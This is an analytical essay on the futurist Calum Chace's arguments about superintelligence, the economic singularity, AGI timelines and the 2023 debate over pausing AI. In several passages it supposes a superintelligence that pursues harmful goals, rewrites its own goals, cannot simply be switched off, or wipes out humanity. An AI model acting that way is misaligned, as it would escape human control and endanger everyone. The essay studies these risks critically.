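# Calum Chace on the risk, timing and promise of superintelligence

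## Calum Chace and his case that superintelligence could bring abundance or extinction

Calum Chace (born 1959) is a British writer and speaker on artificial intelligence. Since the mid-2010s he has argued that a machine much smarter than people could give humanity a vastly better life or wipe it out, and that nobody should assume either outcome. After Oxford he spent two years as a BBC journalist, then had a long business career as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive. He retired in 2012 to write, according to *Calum Chace on Surviving AI* (Danaylov, 2016). In *Can we survive AI*, an interview with Simon Cocking, Chace traced his interest to reading the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil in 1999. Kurzweil persuaded him that intelligent machines might be much closer than he had supposed, but seemed to him "almost wilfully" to ignore what could go wrong.

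Chace's two main non-fiction books are *Surviving AI* (2015), about superintelligence, and *The Economic Singularity* (2016), about jobs. He has also written two thrillers about the first superintelligence, *Pandora's Brain* and *Pandora's Oracle*. He hosts the London Futurists Podcast with the futurist David Wood, and in 2024 he co-founded Conscium, a company that studies machine consciousness and AI safety. He has no technical training in AI and has never claimed to have any.

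Chace defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human, and a superintelligence as an AI so much smarter than any human that we would become the second smartest species on the planet. Chimpanzees hold that place now. In his 2023 essay *The Four Cs*, Chace points out that there are fewer than half a million chimpanzees and eight billion humans, and that the chimpanzees' survival depends entirely on what we decide. A superintelligence with goals that were inconvenient to us could put us in the same position, even if it were not conscious.

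In mathematics and physics, a "singularity" is a point at which the normal rules stop working. The computing pioneer John von Neumann applied the term to human affairs in the 1950s, and Kurzweil later popularized it as a name for the arrival of superintelligence, the technological singularity. In *Two Singularities*, Chace (2015) proposed a second one, the economic singularity, when there are no longer jobs for the vast majority of humans. Chace says he coined the term, and Wood credits him with it in *Disbelieve, accept, resist, steer, simplify, or enhance* (dw2 blog, 2024). In 2015 Chace thought the economic singularity would come well before the technological one, but by 2025 he expected a gap of only a few years.

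### The prize and the penalty

Chace put the stakes most concisely in his essay *Superintelligence: a balanced approach*. The copy on his website is undated, but he most likely wrote it between 2015 and 2020, and in any case before ChatGPT. It ends with an advertisement for *Surviving AI*, which came out in July 2015. On his list of articles, which appears to run from newest to oldest, it comes below a piece that mentions the coronavirus crisis.

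Chace argues that general intelligence is physically possible because evolution, though slow and undirected, organised ordinary matter into the human brain, and that science works faster and with a purpose. He gives little weight to the claim that AGI is impossible. He takes the claim that it is centuries away much more seriously, but thinks it at least plausible that people now alive will see it. His own best guess at the time was the second half of this century. He also sees good reasons to expect an AGI to become a superintelligence fairly quickly. He writes that none of this is certain and that experts disagree on each question.

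A superintelligence that is well disposed towards us might solve all our physical, mental, social and political problems, though Chace allows that new ones could take their place. It might even settle what truth and meaning are. Within a few years humans would probably change almost beyond recognition, either by uploading their minds into computers and merging with the machine or by enhancing their bodies. In a 2015 interview with Sophie Roell, *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, he added immortality and the complete end of poverty to the possible benefits. An indifferent or hostile superintelligence would leave us with extremely bleak prospects, and extinction "would not be the worst possible outcome". The synopsis of Chace's *Surviving AI* contains almost the same line, along with the promise that success would make humans "almost godlike". He told Roell that he expected one extreme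 or the other because the outcomes in the middle seemed less likely.

Chace thinks extinction is likelier than abundance, other things being equal. Humans can live only within narrow limits, with the right air, light, gravity and radiation. A superintelligence could have any goal at all, and might be able to rearrange the planet to achieve it. Very few rearrangements would leave us alive, even if the superintelligence bore us no malice. Chace explained this to Roell with a deliberately absurd example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which human beings contain atoms that an AI could use for its goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

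The strength of this argument depends on the phrase "other things being equal". It treats a superintelligence's goal as a random draw from all conceivable goals, but its makers would try to give it goals that suited them. The share of lethal goals among all conceivable ones is therefore weak evidence about the share among those that engineers would aim for. The danger returns if the engineers aim badly, and Chace's argument here is stronger. People disagree about what human wellbeing is, and each of us wants contradictory things, so it is very hard to write down a goal that would stay good for us forever. A machine given a goal as apparently safe as "Make all humans happy" could satisfy it by strapping each of us into a small coffin with an intravenous feed and a probe in the brain's pleasure centres. A superintelligence might also examine its original goals and decide that it had better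 ones.

Chace nevertheless treats neither doom nor a happy ending as inevitable. The case against an inevitable happy ending is the easier one to make. He writes in the essay that it would be "Panglossian" to suppose that greater intelligence must make a machine more civilised, and complacent to suppose that we could just switch it off. His case against inevitable doom is thin, since he suggests only that we might get lucky, or that a bias towards good outcomes on this issue might be built into the universe "for some reason". He argued it better with Roell, when he said that the outcome would depend largely on us and that we had time to make AI safe. *The Four Cs* gives a different reason again, which is that although some people think catastrophe almost inevitable, we simply don't know what a superintelligence will think and want.

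Not knowing which goal a superintelligence will have rules out certainty, but it doesn't make the odds even. Someone who accepts that most goals would be bad for us should still consider a bad outcome more likely. Chace never claimed the odds were even, and he uses the argument as a reason to act. Safety research would cost far less than dealing with poverty or climate change, so the world would lose only a modest sum if it paid for the research and AGI turned out to be centuries away. It may lose everything if AGI arrives and it has done nothing to prepare. He thinks a ban would fail, which leaves solving the problem as the only option.

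As Chace acknowledges, his evidence that people can rise to such a challenge is mixed. Humanity has lived with the threat of nuclear war since the early 1960s. By his count, it came close to annihilation once in 1962 and four times between 1979 and 1995. In two of those cases, a single Soviet officer (Vasili Arkhipov in 1962 and Stanislav Petrov in 1983) prevented it by departing from procedure. Chace writes that our survival may show ingenuity, but "more likely we have simply been lucky".

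### Abundance without jobs

Part of the good future that Chace describes doesn't need a superintelligence. It needs machines that can do whatever humans do for money, and do it cheaper, better and faster. Economists have usually replied that automation has gone on for centuries without causing lasting unemployment. It makes production more efficient, which creates wealth, then demand, then new jobs. Chace accepts this as history, with one exception. In 1915 there were 21.5 million horses working in America, mostly pulling vehicles, and today the country has about 2 million horses. (In other pieces he gives the first figure as 22 million.)

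When machines took over muscle work, horses had nothing else to offer, but humans could move into work that needed a mind. Chace claims that machines are now taking over that work as well. His essay *Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism* addresses creativity and empathy, the abilities usually proposed as safe from automation. He writes that AI systems are already creative, and that they can read human emotions and supply the same appearance of empathy that people often put on at work. He expects new jobs to keep appearing but sees no reason why humans should be the ones to get them.

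The economist Robin Hanson, in *On Economic Singularity*, was unconvinced by the 2016 book. He argued that every earlier automation boom had produced impressive demonstrations and claims that this time was different. Machines could have been improving exponentially towards full automation for centuries, he wrote, and could still have centuries to go. Chace had cited a forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, made in May 2015, that machines would show common sense within a decade. Hanson offered to bet $5,000 to Chace's $100 that machines would not reach full human-level common sense in that time.

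*The Economic Singularity*, a discussion paper posted on Chace's website in mid-2026 with the same title as his book, still gives AI's lack of common sense as the main reason it has not taken over whole jobs. By that reasoning, Hanson would not have lost his $5,000. But the paper also lists legal analysis, medical diagnosis, software engineering and scientific research among the things AI can now do, which makes "centuries" look like the worse of the two guesses.

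In a Forbes article of 28 September, Chace (2025) grouped common misunderstandings about AI under the Five As: Automation, Aims, Awesome, Abundance and Avalanche. Automation covers his dispute with economists. He now thinks 2040 is "a very reasonable possibility" for the economic singularity, which is later than the leaders of the big AI companies have suggested. He puts the delay down to human inertia, which slows the adoption of new machines.

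Aims is his name for the worry that life without a job would have no meaning. Chace thinks this is mostly a worry of people with interesting jobs. He cites a 2024 Gallup survey of 128,000 people in which only 20% reported a meaningful connection to their work. He says that aristocrats lived without jobs for centuries and had the best lives available, and that comfortably-off retired people and children manage without jobs too. He argues under Awesome that release from paid work could bring "a second Renaissance", in which people study, travel, play and take on projects they choose themselves. He expects some to get bored and drink too much. The result would be what the writer Kevin Kelly calls a protopia, a world that is already good and keeps getting a little better, rather than a utopia.

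The examples of the aristocrat and the pensioner are limited because both have an income. Chace agrees that money is the real problem and discusses it under the heading Abundance. He dislikes universal basic income, a flat payment to every citizen, because people's needs differ and a basic income would leave them poor in a society of enormous wealth. Income must still move from the owners of the machines to everybody else, and if a good life stays expensive, the taxes will be heavy and the rich will avoid them. So he wants to make a good life cheaper. Twenty years before he wrote *Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism*, not even a rich person could call up any piece of music at will, but by the time he wrote it, a Spotify subscription cost $10 a month. He wants a "Clothify" and a "Constructify" to do the same for clothes and housing. This would require removing expensive human labour from production,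 making energy very cheap, and using AI to cut waste.

Music is an easy example for Chace because a digital copy costs almost nothing. Housing is harder, because automation can lower the cost of building a house but can't create more land where people want to live. Chace concedes that some costs will remain, and that beachfront property, handmade goods and original Aston Martins will stay scarce. This is one reason he wants to keep markets, which he considers the best way known to allocate scarce things. Other writers had called for "fully automated luxury communism". Chace replaced "communism" with "capitalism" because he thinks communism gives absolute power to a ruling elite. He had earlier been less sure of capitalism, and the original subtitle of *The Economic Singularity* was "Artificial intelligence and the death of capitalism".

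Avalanche, the last of the five, is about speed. Chace expects something close to full employment almost to the end, rather than the trade-by-trade rise in unemployment that most people picture. He thinks people will change jobs increasingly fast, because as long as some work remains that only humans can do, demand will shift towards it. He then expects machines to learn that work too, and nearly everyone to lose their job within a short time. This makes the theory awkward to test. According to the 2026 paper, the largest economies are close to full employment, which is what Chace's account predicts, but also what someone who thinks him quite wrong would predict. The paper includes a question to readers about whether any metric could better forecast when the job losses will come.

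### Who would own the machines

Chace's co-host, Wood, challenges the weakest point in this picture in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, posted on the dw2 blog on 23 December 2025. He accepts that AI could provide more than enough for everyone, but worries about the few people who will control systems close to AGI. Once machines do almost every job better than humans, most people will have no economic value and no power over these owners. Each owner will also have reason to fear the others, since a further advance in AI could give one of them a brief and decisive lead. Wood expects an unstable world with a real risk of first strikes, in which the owners put their own security ahead of everyone else's needs. The incentives are enough to cause this even if the owners aren't bad people. He wants action well before the economic singularity, because afterwards the rest of us will have no leverage.

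Wood uses Chace's term but does not name him, and Chace has published no direct reply that can be found. His Forbes article does bear on the point. In it he imagines the owners retreating to fortified islands while everybody else starves, and argues that this would ruin the owners because their machines would be useless without customers. Hanson had already answered a similar claim in the 2016 book by arguing that an economy can do fine when average demand is high and growing, even if the median person's demand falls. Owners whose machines can make anything they want could trade with one another and wouldn't need the rest of us as customers.

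The other passage is in the 2026 discussion paper, which presents much of its argument as a story set in 2033 and 2034. One owner of a big AI company fights government regulation and finds that his only supporters are people he pays. Two others hand their companies over to their governments. In the story's words, "When push came to shove, presidents proved more powerful than plutocrats." That may prove true, but the story assumes the answer that Wood doubts. It also mostly shifts the danger to governments, since a president who commands the machines would be just the kind of near-omnipotent person Wood fears. The paper comes closer to this concern in its closing list of open questions, which includes whether voters can keep their power "when the productive economy doesn't need them".

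Ten years earlier Chace had sounded much more like Wood. In *Two Singularities* he saw "great danger" in a world where most people lived on state handouts while a small minority owned nearly everything. That minority would be immensely tempted to separate itself from the rest, cognitively and physically as well as economically. He told Roell that this minority might quickly become a different species.

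### Whether "optimist" is the right word

Chace rejects optimism as an attitude, though a reader who met him through the second Renaissance and Clothify would probably call him an optimist. "Optimism, like pessimism, is a bias, and to be avoided," he writes at the end of the balanced-approach essay, adding that summoning the determination to rise to a challenge is a virtue. He asks people to work for the good outcome without knowing whether it will come, whereas an optimist would expect it.

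His interviews are consistent with this. He told Roell that he was "reasonably hopeful". When she later rephrased this as "optimistic" and suggested that he was also pretty nervous, he answered "I am" and went on to talk about huge promise and huge peril. He told Cocking that the outcomes could be wonderful, "but only if we navigate the changes intelligently". He does not call himself an optimist in any accessible essay or interview, though he describes Kurzweil as "too optimistic" and seemingly devoid of doubt.

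Chace is more optimistic about jobs than about superintelligence. In *Fully Automated Luxury Capitalism* he accuses economists who dismiss technological unemployment of being "profoundly pessimistic", implying that a world that still needed human labour would be a disappointment. But even for jobs, the wonderful outcome depends on a plan for the transition, and the 2026 paper states that no such plan exists.

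## When Chace expects AGI and superintelligence

In the balanced-approach essay, Chace guessed that the first AGI would arrive in the second half of this century and become a superintelligence "within weeks or months rather than years", which would leave little time to react. He added that a sudden breakthrough in machine learning or cognitive neuroscience could shorten the wait for AGI dramatically, so it would be unwise to count on having decades to prepare. In *Two Singularities*, from September 2015, he wrote that superintelligence was probably decades rather than years away, but "quite likely this century". The notes to *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities with Calum Chace* (2019), a podcast interview, also place both singularities in this century.

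His predictions about jobs have been more specific and more often wrong. In *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, a Future of Life Institute interview published in July 2025, he recalled that his first article on AI, in 1980, had predicted that work would be automated within a few years. He had not yet heard of Amara's Law, the observation that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. By 2015 he expected AI to cause lasting unemployment within three decades (by 2045).

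Chace expected drivers to be the first to lose their jobs to automation. In *Don't panic*, written after the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's 2016 election victory, he predicted that the public would panic about jobs "in a decade or so", within a few years of self-driving vehicles starting to displace human drivers. In his series *Bumps on the Road to the Economic Singularity*, he imagined that self-driving vehicles would be widespread by the mid-2020s and most people would be unemployed by the early 2040s. In an undated interview with the Mixed Migration Centre, he called the economic singularity very likely and said it might come "maybe in 30 years".

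Chace made his most precise forecast in an email to the computer scientist Daniel Lemire. According to Lemire (2017), Chace predicted that official statistics would show fewer than 250,000 tractor-trailer drivers in the US by 2030. The workforce Lemire was discussing was large enough for a million drivers to lose their jobs. With about four years left, the forecast looks likely to fail. In September 2025 Chace described driving as fully automated only "in some environments", and in mid-2026 he wrote that AIs were not yet taking over entire jobs at scale.

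### Calum's Rule

Chace has a rule, which he calls Calum's Rule, that forecasts should specify the time frame. In *Forecasts should specify the timeframe*, he argues that many quarrels about AI look like deep philosophical differences but are really about dates. Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng replied that he worried about evil AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars. Yet Ng allowed that killer robots might come in the far future. Yann LeCun put any AI apocalypse at least a few decades off. Oren Etzioni thought superintelligence lay beyond the foreseeable horizon, but he relied on a survey in which most respondents set the minimum wait at only 25 years. Chace thinks that technology executives who deny technological unemployment are similarly looking five or ten years ahead, and he agrees with them over that period.

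His own forecasts follow the rule, but often loosely. "The second half of this century" spans fifty years, and "this century" would fit any date up to 2100. The rule also doesn't require a clear definition of the event or a probability, and a useful forecast needs both. A forecast quoted in a discussion at Astral Codex Ten, a blog, includes a date, a definition and a probability: a 25% chance by 2027 of an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. None of Chace's forecasts includes a numerical probability. The truck-driver forecast is the easiest to score, because it includes a date and a figure that the government publishes.

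### Why he expects speed

Chace expects rapid progress mainly because of the growth in computing power. In the essay on Calum's Rule he projects machines 128 times more powerful in ten years, 8,000 times in twenty and a million times in thirty. These figures match a doubling every eighteen months, rounded to 7, 13 and 20 doublings. *The Four Cs* adds data as a second source of growth. Chace concedes there that the latest language models had already used most of the data on the internet, but he expects the supply to keep doubling every couple of years. By 2025 he was calling the improvement of machines "faster-than-exponential", because better algorithms multiply the gains from better chips.

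To show what exponential growth feels like, Chace asks readers to imagine a waterproofed football stadium. The referee puts one drop of water on the pitch, two drops a minute later, then four, and so on. By his figures the stadium is only 7% full after 45 minutes, when spectators in the back seats are still remarking on the odd sight below, but after 49 minutes it is full and they have drowned. (Four doublings before the end, it should be one-sixteenth full, or 6.25%.)

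The size of the stadium hardly affects how long it takes to fill, since one eight times as large would take only three more minutes. This is the most useful part of the example for Chace's case, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs. If his estimate were a thousand times too low, reaching the required power would take only about ten more doublings, or fifteen years at his rate.

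But the example assumes that the doubling never slows and that the rising water is itself the danger, whereas computing power is only an input to AI. Twice as much of it need not produce a machine that is twice as capable, and if each improvement takes more computing power than the last, exponential growth in computing could yield only steady progress. And while a spectator who knows the volume of the stadium can work out when it will be full, there is no agreed way to measure how far today's systems are from AGI, or even to tell whether more computing power would get them there.

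Unlike water, AI's abilities also rise unevenly, so a machine can be far above the human level at one part of a job while another part still requires a person. Chace (2025) himself gives a good example in *The Road to Superintelligence*. About a decade earlier, Geoffrey Hinton had said that radiologists would soon lose their jobs. Machines can now read scans better than people, but they have not replaced radiologists, who also compare notes with colleagues, make decisions and work in a messy, fast-changing hospital.

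### What changed after GPT-4

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *The Four Cs* opens with how much it stunned people who follow AI closely. That June, Chace and Wood recorded *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence* (2023) for their podcast. The episode notes say the timelines for superintelligence had shortened, but don't say by how much. They also mention two "big bangs" that caused dramatic progress in AI, and raise the question of what the next might bring. The mid-2026 discussion paper, *The Economic Singularity*, identifies the first as the arrival in 2012 of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The second was the transformer in 2017, the design used to build large language models. The paper leaves open whether AI will get common sense from scale alone, from "world models" that learn by interacting with real or simulated surroundings, or from a third big bang.

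This complicates the stadium analogy, because if AGI needs another invention on the scale of the transformer, we can't predict when it will come from the growth of computing power, though cheaper computing lets more people try. Chace's early warning about a sudden breakthrough has held up better than the date it qualified.

Since then he has published dates for the economic singularity but no date of his own for AGI or superintelligence. He comes closest in the September 2025 Forbes article, which puts the economic singularity in 2040 and separates it from superintelligence by a few years. His comment there that "there is more to life than jobs" suggests that he expects jobs to disappear before superintelligence arrives. If so, superintelligence would arrive in the early or middle 2040s, but this is an inference, and Chace says that no one knows.

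In *The Road to Superintelligence*, published that November, he wrote that most people in AI expected superintelligence within "the next few years or decades", and gave 2030 as one common estimate without adopting it. He also redefined superintelligence as an AI that can perform any cognitive task an adult human can. This is close to his old definition of AGI, a term he now thought people should probably retire. He allowed that such a machine would be far beyond us in many respects. Even so, a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is easier to meet under this definition than under the old one, which required a machine that makes us the second smartest species.

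The article lists 21 human capabilities and features that Chace thought machines still lacked, including generating one's own goals, planning over months or years, inventing new concepts to explain the world, and common sense. He expects superintelligence, or something very near it, once machines have all 21. The list would be hard to use to judge how close superintelligence is, because its first item is conscious experience. Chace notes that philosophers and scientists disagree about how to test for consciousness and whether superintelligence needs it.

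The 2026 paper is a little bolder about jobs. It suggests "maybe it will be sometime in the 2030s", because some heads of AI companies have a record of over-optimism. Its story is set in 2033, as one realistic scenario rather than a forecast. In the story, companies release agents that can do any human task unsupervised, and within months these replace people in most jobs in the developed world. Such agents would already be superintelligent by the Forbes definition of a few months earlier. The story drops the gap of a few years and much of the delay that Chace had blamed on human inertia.

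The published notes to Chace's latest interviews still give no date. The notes to Future Around & Find Out's *What's Our Plan If AI Really Does Take All the Jobs* (May 2026) list "roughly when" full automation will come as a topic but give no year. Those to Friedenberg's *Calum Chace on Machine Consciousness* (September 2026) are about whether machines could have feelings.

| Date of forecast | Source | Event | Timing and stated confidence |
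|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, recalled in 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Automation of work | Within a few years; he says he was wrong |
| September 2015 | Chace, *Two Singularities* | Superintelligence | Probably decades away, "quite likely this century" |
| September 2015 | Chace, *Two Singularities* | AI causes job losses | Within three decades |
| About 2015–2020 | Chace, balanced-approach essay | First AGI | Second half of the century, as a "best guess"; superintelligence weeks or months later |
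| Reported January 2017 | Lemire | Fewer than 250,000 US tractor-trailer drivers | By 2030 |
| After November 2016 | Chace, *Don't panic* | Public panic over jobs | "In a decade or so" |
| Undated | Chace, *Bumps on the Road* | Most people unemployed | By the early 2040s, as a scenario |
| Undated | Mixed Migration Centre | Economic singularity | "Maybe in 30 years"; very likely to happen |
| February 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* | Both singularities | Likely this century |
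| September 2025 | Chace, Forbes | Economic singularity | 2040 "a very reasonable possibility"; a few years' gap to superintelligence |
| November 2025 | Chace, *The Road to Superintelligence* | Superintelligence, newly defined | No date of his own; cites 2030 as a common estimate |
| Mid-2026 | *The Economic Singularity* | Economic singularity | "Maybe" the 2030s |

ChatGPT seems to have changed Chace's forecast for the end of jobs surprisingly little. In 2015 his date was 2045 at the latest, and ten years later he suggested 2040. His forecast for superintelligence changed more, from some time after 2050 to within a few years of the economic singularity.

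### How his dates compare in late 2026

Many forecasters expect powerful AI sooner than Chace does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, argued in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AGI could arrive by 2029. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded in July, the philosopher Toby Ord argued for considering a broad range of dates and thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects smarter-than-human AI to be catastrophic if it comes this decade. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), as updated in December 2025, does not rule out such an AI within a year or two, and MIRI would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

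Chace's forecast of 2040 for jobs, with superintelligence a few years later, is closer to that of an older survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited in The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality*. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. Each of these forecasts is for a slightly different event, so a difference of a few years between them may mean very little.

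Chace's distrust of company leaders' dates has some support. According to a collection of predictions by Lockwood, Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and two months later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it could come "as early as 2026". Amodei's forecast names a year but is almost impossible to get wrong, because "as early as" gives only the start of a range, and superintelligence could arrive after 2026 without refuting it.

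AI's abilities have nevertheless grown very fast. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 458* that AI passed a bar exam test in March 2023, reached silver medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and co-authored new proofs in 2025.

That makes the second half of the century seem a late guess for AGI. It does not settle how near AGI is, because much human work, unlike a proof, has neither a clearly stated goal nor a way to check the answer.

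The computer scientist Cal Newport would put the date much later. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) says that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", if it is possible at all, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He also dismisses the hope that AI systems will close the gap by programming better versions of themselves. Calum's Rule can't resolve this disagreement, because Newport and Chace differ on what is missing as well as on the date. Chace thinks one more big bang may be needed, or perhaps none.

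## Chace on pausing and regulating advanced AI

Chace long thought it impossible to stop building towards superintelligence, even though that is the most cautious response if nobody can say when it will arrive. He called such a halt "relinquishment", and in the balanced-approach essay he gave several reasons why it would fail. Nobody can tell in advance which research will lead to AGI, so a government would have to ban everything that might conceivably contribute, which would do immense harm. The ban would also be almost impossible to enforce, because a better AI gives any company, government or army too great an advantage over its rivals. Even if they all held back, computing gets cheaper every year, so what only the richest laboratories could afford would come within reach of modest ones, then of wealthy hobbyists, and a few years later of schoolchildren with desktop computers.

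Chace's claim that nobody can identify the dangerous research has held up worst. When he made it, AGI might have come from any of many small projects. By 2023 the most capable systems came from enormous training runs, which were easy to distinguish from ordinary research.

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but said other AI research could continue. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua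 Bengio and Stuart Russell.

*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI's reply to critics, proposes drawing the line by the total computation used in a training run, because this is a good guide to how powerful the system will be. A pause could apply to runs above a set amount. This largely meets Chace's objection as long as power depends on scale. But if AGI needs another invention as significant as the transformer, the decisive work could come from a project far below any threshold.

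Chace did not change his mind at once. A week after the letter, Wood asked him on their podcast whether GPT-4 had changed his views. The notes to London Futurists' *GPT-4 and the Two Singularities* (2023) still list "the infeasibility of the idea of AGI relinquishment" as a topic. Over the next month, the two hosts invited three guests to debate the pause.

### The podcast debate

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, came first and was scathing. Chace reports in *Pedro Domingos* that he thought existing systems were nowhere near AGI and put its arrival at "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude", or from ten years to a thousand. He found it laughable that experts and regulators could make AI safe beyond reasonable doubt in six months, when half a century had not been enough to agree on how to regulate the internet. He worried more about criminals,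 who would keep improving their AI whatever everyone else did. He argued that a pause would be like freezing the design of police cars while criminals drove faster and faster ones. In a discussion published by the Rotman School of Management, he complained that AI was moving too slowly, because if it is going to cure cancer, we should want the cure as soon as possible.

The police-car comparison works for fraud and hacking, where both sides use similar tools. It works less well against FLI's proposal, which covered only training runs that very few organisations could carry out. Domingos's argument about the six months was stronger.

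Kenn Cukier, deputy executive editor of The Economist, followed on 19 April. Chace counts him among the opponents of a pause, but the notes to London Futurists' *A defence of human uniqueness against AI encroachment, with Kenn Cukier* (2023) cover a more basic question, whether a machine can have general intelligence at all. Cukier thinks it may be impossible, and stresses the human ability to reframe a problem with a new mental model. If he were certain, he would have no superintelligence to fear, but since he thinks only that it may be impossible, his view leaves open how much risk is acceptable if he is wrong.

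Jaan Tallinn, who led much of the engineering behind Skype and co-founded FLI, argued for the pause. Chace reports in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* that FLI chose six months partly for tactical reasons. If the laboratories could not agree even to that, they would reveal that they were in a competition they couldn't control. Six months was also too short for China to overtake the United States. Tallinn admitted that he wanted a longer pause, perhaps an indefinite one. He hoped the US government would make AI laboratories register, then forbid any model that required more than 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs). He accepted that military action might one day be needed to stop a state or organisation that persisted.

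Tallinn also answered the argument from competition, saying that the laboratories were in a "suicide race". If the first uncontrollable machine kills everybody, its owner gains nothing by building it before a rival does. He compared this to a mass murderer on the loose. Even if you knew the murderer would kill your family, you wouldn't kill them yourself. The argument is persuasive if you share his estimate of the danger. But leaders of a laboratory who think the danger is small would still expect to gain from winning, so voluntary restraint can last only as long as the least worried competitor goes along with it.

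The hosts' own debate came out on 3 May. In his written account of it, *London Futurists Podcast*, Chace says he used to think pausing or stopping was impossible, because no company or army would put up with losing all the time. He now had the impression that most people outside the AI world would impose a moratorium if it were up to them. With enough media attention, perhaps after the next big product launch, public opinion in the US and Europe could force politicians to act. The notes to London Futurists' *GPT* (2023) mention the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed public opinion about the nuclear arms race, as a precedent.

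Chace had found no flaw in his old argument from competition, but he thought voters might overrule it. Voters can't force the government to act in every country, and for China he had a separate argument. He wrote that China would not use an American pause to catch up, because the Communist Party has a horror of powerful minds outside its control and had already told its technology companies to slow down. This argument looks much weaker in late 2026. The Party may want a great deal of AI even if it insists on controlling it, and Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) and trail the leading American developers by only some months.

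Chace thought a pause was possible but did not campaign for one. He saw some benefits, such as more people working on alignment and perhaps a consensus on regulation. But he expected a six-month pause to become indefinite, because it could take years or decades to find out whether permanent, provable alignment is achievable, and he doubted that it is. He wrote that it would be "tragic" to give up a technology that might end war, poverty and even death if the safety work then proved impossible. He never states outright in his account whether he wanted the pause to happen. He does call himself an optimist in it, contrary to his usual practice, just after repeating that optimism is a bias.

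His doubts about alignment remove the usual reason for a pause, which is to give researchers time to solve it. The episode notes also mention using the time to work out which starting designs would make a superintelligence more likely to treat us well, a purpose that suits his views better.

### Cease, the first of the Four Cs

Chace's scheme for the possible outcomes, the Four Cs, was part of that debate, and he gave it an essay of its own around the middle of 2023. The four scenarios are:

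- Cease: everyone stops developing advanced AI, permanently.
- Control: we find a way to constrain machines much smarter than ourselves, and go on constraining them forever.
- Catastrophe: a superintelligence wipes us out, on purpose or through indifference.
- Consent: a superintelligence lets us carry on, helps us, or allows us to merge with it.

In the essay, Chace allows that a moratorium might hold in the West and in China, where almost all advanced AI came from, but he doesn't believe it could hold everywhere forever. As computing power and data grow, he expects advanced AI to come within reach of states such as Russia and North Korea, organised crime, and "errant billionaires". In his account of the May debate, he adds the problem that safety researchers call overhang. The world may at some point have the computing power and techniques to create AGI without anybody realising it for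 a while. This hidden potential could build up during a long moratorium, and the first people to exploit it might be those who had ignored the rules.

Cease is permanent by definition, so it doesn't include a temporary pause. The notes to the May episode place such a pause under Control, as a way to hold back AI's abilities while safety research catches up. Chace blurred this distinction in the same month by defining relinquishment as "pausing or stopping".

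The following month Chace and Wood returned to the subject in *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence*. The published notes cover reasons why Cease looked more credible than it had a few years earlier, whether it might become a "Plan B", dictators who turned away from acquiring or using very dangerous weapons, and the difficulties facing a "Turing Police" that would watch for dangerous AI projects. The notes don't attribute these points to either host, so they don't show how far Chace himself had moved. In his essay from about the same time, he still called it implausible that all humans could refrain forever.

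### The red button

Chace took up regulation in an essay that must date from about November 2023, since he places the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier. A reader who saw only the title of *Government regulation of AI is like pressing a big red danger button* would expect an attack on regulation. The button in fact stands for the development of advanced AI. Chace asks the reader to imagine a laboratory with a big red button in it. Pressing the button will give the whole human race long, healthy and prosperous lives, repair the environment and reduce inequality. It may also cause human extinction within five to ten years, with a probability somewhere between 2% and 25%. (These are the terms of the thought experiment, and Chace doesn't offer them as his own forecast.)

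Chace has asked audiences around the world this question. A few people want him to press the button, most laugh nervously and then vote against it, and a surprising number have no opinion. He guesses that those with no opinion don't think the question is serious, and he insists that it is.

He then asks why, if most people would leave the button alone, there are no mass protests against AI. FLI's proposal had attracted signatures and press coverage but not wide public interest, and no major political party anywhere had made controlling superintelligence one of its top three priorities. Chace answers that most people are confused about AI and can't tell whether to treat the danger as science fiction. Much of the pressure for regulation came instead from the heads of the AI companies.

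This complicates the hope he expressed in May. People may well oppose a gamble when a speaker describes it and asks for a show of hands, yet never think about it when they vote. The button also makes refusal look easier than it is. In the laboratory, one person decides once, and if that person refuses, nothing happens. By Chace's own account of competition, there are many buttons, and refusing to press one doesn't stop anyone from pressing another.

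Chace ends the essay by arguing that we have only limited power to guide how technology evolves, and more freedom to adapt our institutions to its effects. He does not call for a halt to AI development. The institutions he wants to adapt include government regulation, which he says requires politicians who understand AI, and that in turn requires the rest of us to understand it. He calls a basic understanding of AI "a fundamental civic duty". He doesn't specify what the regulations should be. A reader who had just voted against the button might find this conclusion mild, since better-informed institutions would still have to cope with a machine that somebody had built anyway.

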